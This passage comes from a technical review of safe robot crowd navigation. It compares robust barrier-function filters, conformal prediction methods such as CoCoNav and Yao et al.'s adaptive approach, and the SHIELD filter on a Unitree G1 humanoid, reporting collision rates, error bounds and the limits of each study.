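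Tests among stationary obstacles varied the robot's position error and lidar noise separately. With lidar noise at 0.001, raising the standard deviation of the position error from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the plain filter's collision rate from 0.2% to 15.5%. With the position error kept at 0.01, raising the lidar noise to 0.1 increased the rate to only 7.7%. The robust filter had no collisions in any of these three conditions. When both errors were at their largest, the collision rate was 1.8% with the robust filter and 58.3% with the plain filter.

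Long and colleagues also ran the robust filter on a real wheeled robot in a laboratory with random obstacles and three people walking about. They ran 50 trials with each of three body shapes, and none of the 150 trials ended in a collision. The robot always reached its goal in its original shape, but got stuck in 16% and 10% of trials with the two larger shapes.

This is much stronger evidence than a single demonstration. If all 150 trials had the same collision risk, the result would rule out a collision rate above about 2% with 95% confidence. For one shape, the upper limit is about 6%. These figures apply only to that laboratory and to the behavior of those people, who may have helped by keeping out of the robot's way. The controller also followed a planned path rather than a learned policy.

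### Learning from recent prediction errors

Conformal methods can correct for a poor predictor while the robot is running. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses adaptive conformal inference to estimate how far each predicted position may be from the true one. The method raises this estimate when the actual error exceeds it and lowers it slightly otherwise. If the target is for errors to exceed the estimate 10% of the time, each increase is nine times as large as each decrease, so the two balance when the target is met. The method runs several versions with different step sizes together and favours those that have recently worked best.

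The system trains its policy with a limit on how far the robot may intrude into circles around people's predicted positions, and it has no CBF filter. The circles grow with the estimated error, which the policy also observes. In simulated crowds like those in training, the policy succeeded in 96.93% of runs and collided in 2.93%. A policy without the estimates or the limit succeeded in 92.67%. Adding only the estimates raised this to 94.08%, a gain smaller than the variation between results, so most of the improvement seems to come from the limit. The limit also slowed the robot, increasing its average travel time from 12.9 to 17.5 seconds.

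Yao and colleagues then changed the pedestrians' speeds and the rule they followed, and made them walk in groups. Unlike the *DiffCVaR* tests with known parameters, these changes test the predictor as well as the policy. Yao and colleagues report that their policy kept a high success rate in all three cases, while competing methods got much worse. They also ran the policy on a real wheeled robot in sparse and dense crowds.

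*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal bounds to check a planner's actions at run time. The planner first proposes a trajectory using soft penalties, so its optimization stays feasible even when the bounds are wide. A separate check accepts the trajectory only if it keeps enough clearance from every tracked person after allowing for prediction error. Otherwise, the robot checks a set of slower or braking manoeuvres. If none passes, it brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action.

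Their guarantee counts some of the failures that other proofs assume away. Over a long run, the share of steps with too little clearance is at most the sum of

- the chosen error rate,
- a term that shrinks over time,
- the share of steps with a missed pedestrian, and
- the share with no certified action.

The shrinking term can stay large for a long time because it falls only with the logarithm of the number of steps. It is also proportional to a tuning constant, so a smaller constant gives a tighter bound. With a constant of 1, the term is 23 percentage points after 1,000 steps and still 11 after a million.

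Guo and colleagues also combine the prediction errors for all people into one number. If the predicted positions of 20 people are each wrong by 10 cm, the combined error is 45 cm, and a bound that covers it adds at least 45 cm of clearance around every person. This makes the check conservative in a large crowd. They tested the system in simulation and on a four-legged robot.

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) simulates how people react to the robot's planned path and measures the prediction errors in those simulations. The robot then plans again with the new error bounds, and the two steps alternate. The method accounts for the robot's influence on people only as well as the simulator models it. The evidence for the method comes from simulated crowds.

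### Learning how the real robot differs from its model

Better predictions of people do not help if the robot fails to follow its commands. *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), from the group that developed *CBF-RL*, learns this tracking error and keeps the filter that *CBF-RL* removes before deployment. It models a Unitree G1 as a point with a heading that follows velocity commands. A generative network, trained on about six minutes of real walking with each of two walking controllers, predicts the difference between the model's motion and the robot's. The network uses the last four states and commands, which helps it capture delays and other effects that a single reading would miss.

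The filter first subtracts the predicted average error from the command, so if the robot tends to move forward 0.1 m/s too fast, the filter commands 0.1 m/s less. It then applies a barrier condition to the expected next value of h, with an extra margin that grows with the error's variance in the direction of the obstacle. The Freedman bound described earlier, which limits the risk over a short window of steps, sets how strict this condition is.

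In Yang and colleagues' tests among fixed obstacles, the G1 did not fully clear an obstacle when it only followed a planned path. With a plain CBF filter, it either hit the obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach the goal, depending on how cautious the filter was. With *SHIELD*, it passed without contact. In outdoor tests with pedestrians, an operator steered the robot directly toward people or let it stand still until someone came too close, and the filter kept it away from them. Yang and colleagues do not report the number of trials, so these tests give no collision rate.

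The proof of the filter's condition covers one obstacle, although the robot also avoided several at once. The risk limit applies to each time window separately. In the simulations, a window lasted 0.1 seconds, so a 20-second run contained 200 of them. To keep the total risk within 5% by summing the limits, each window's limit would have to be 0.025%.

The training data came from walking without obstacles under unfiltered commands. Near a person, the filter may command a sudden stop or reversal, which could cause a larger tracking error than any in the data. The filter corrected commands 100 times a second but updated the error prediction only every 1.2 seconds, so the prediction could be out of date when the robot had to react.
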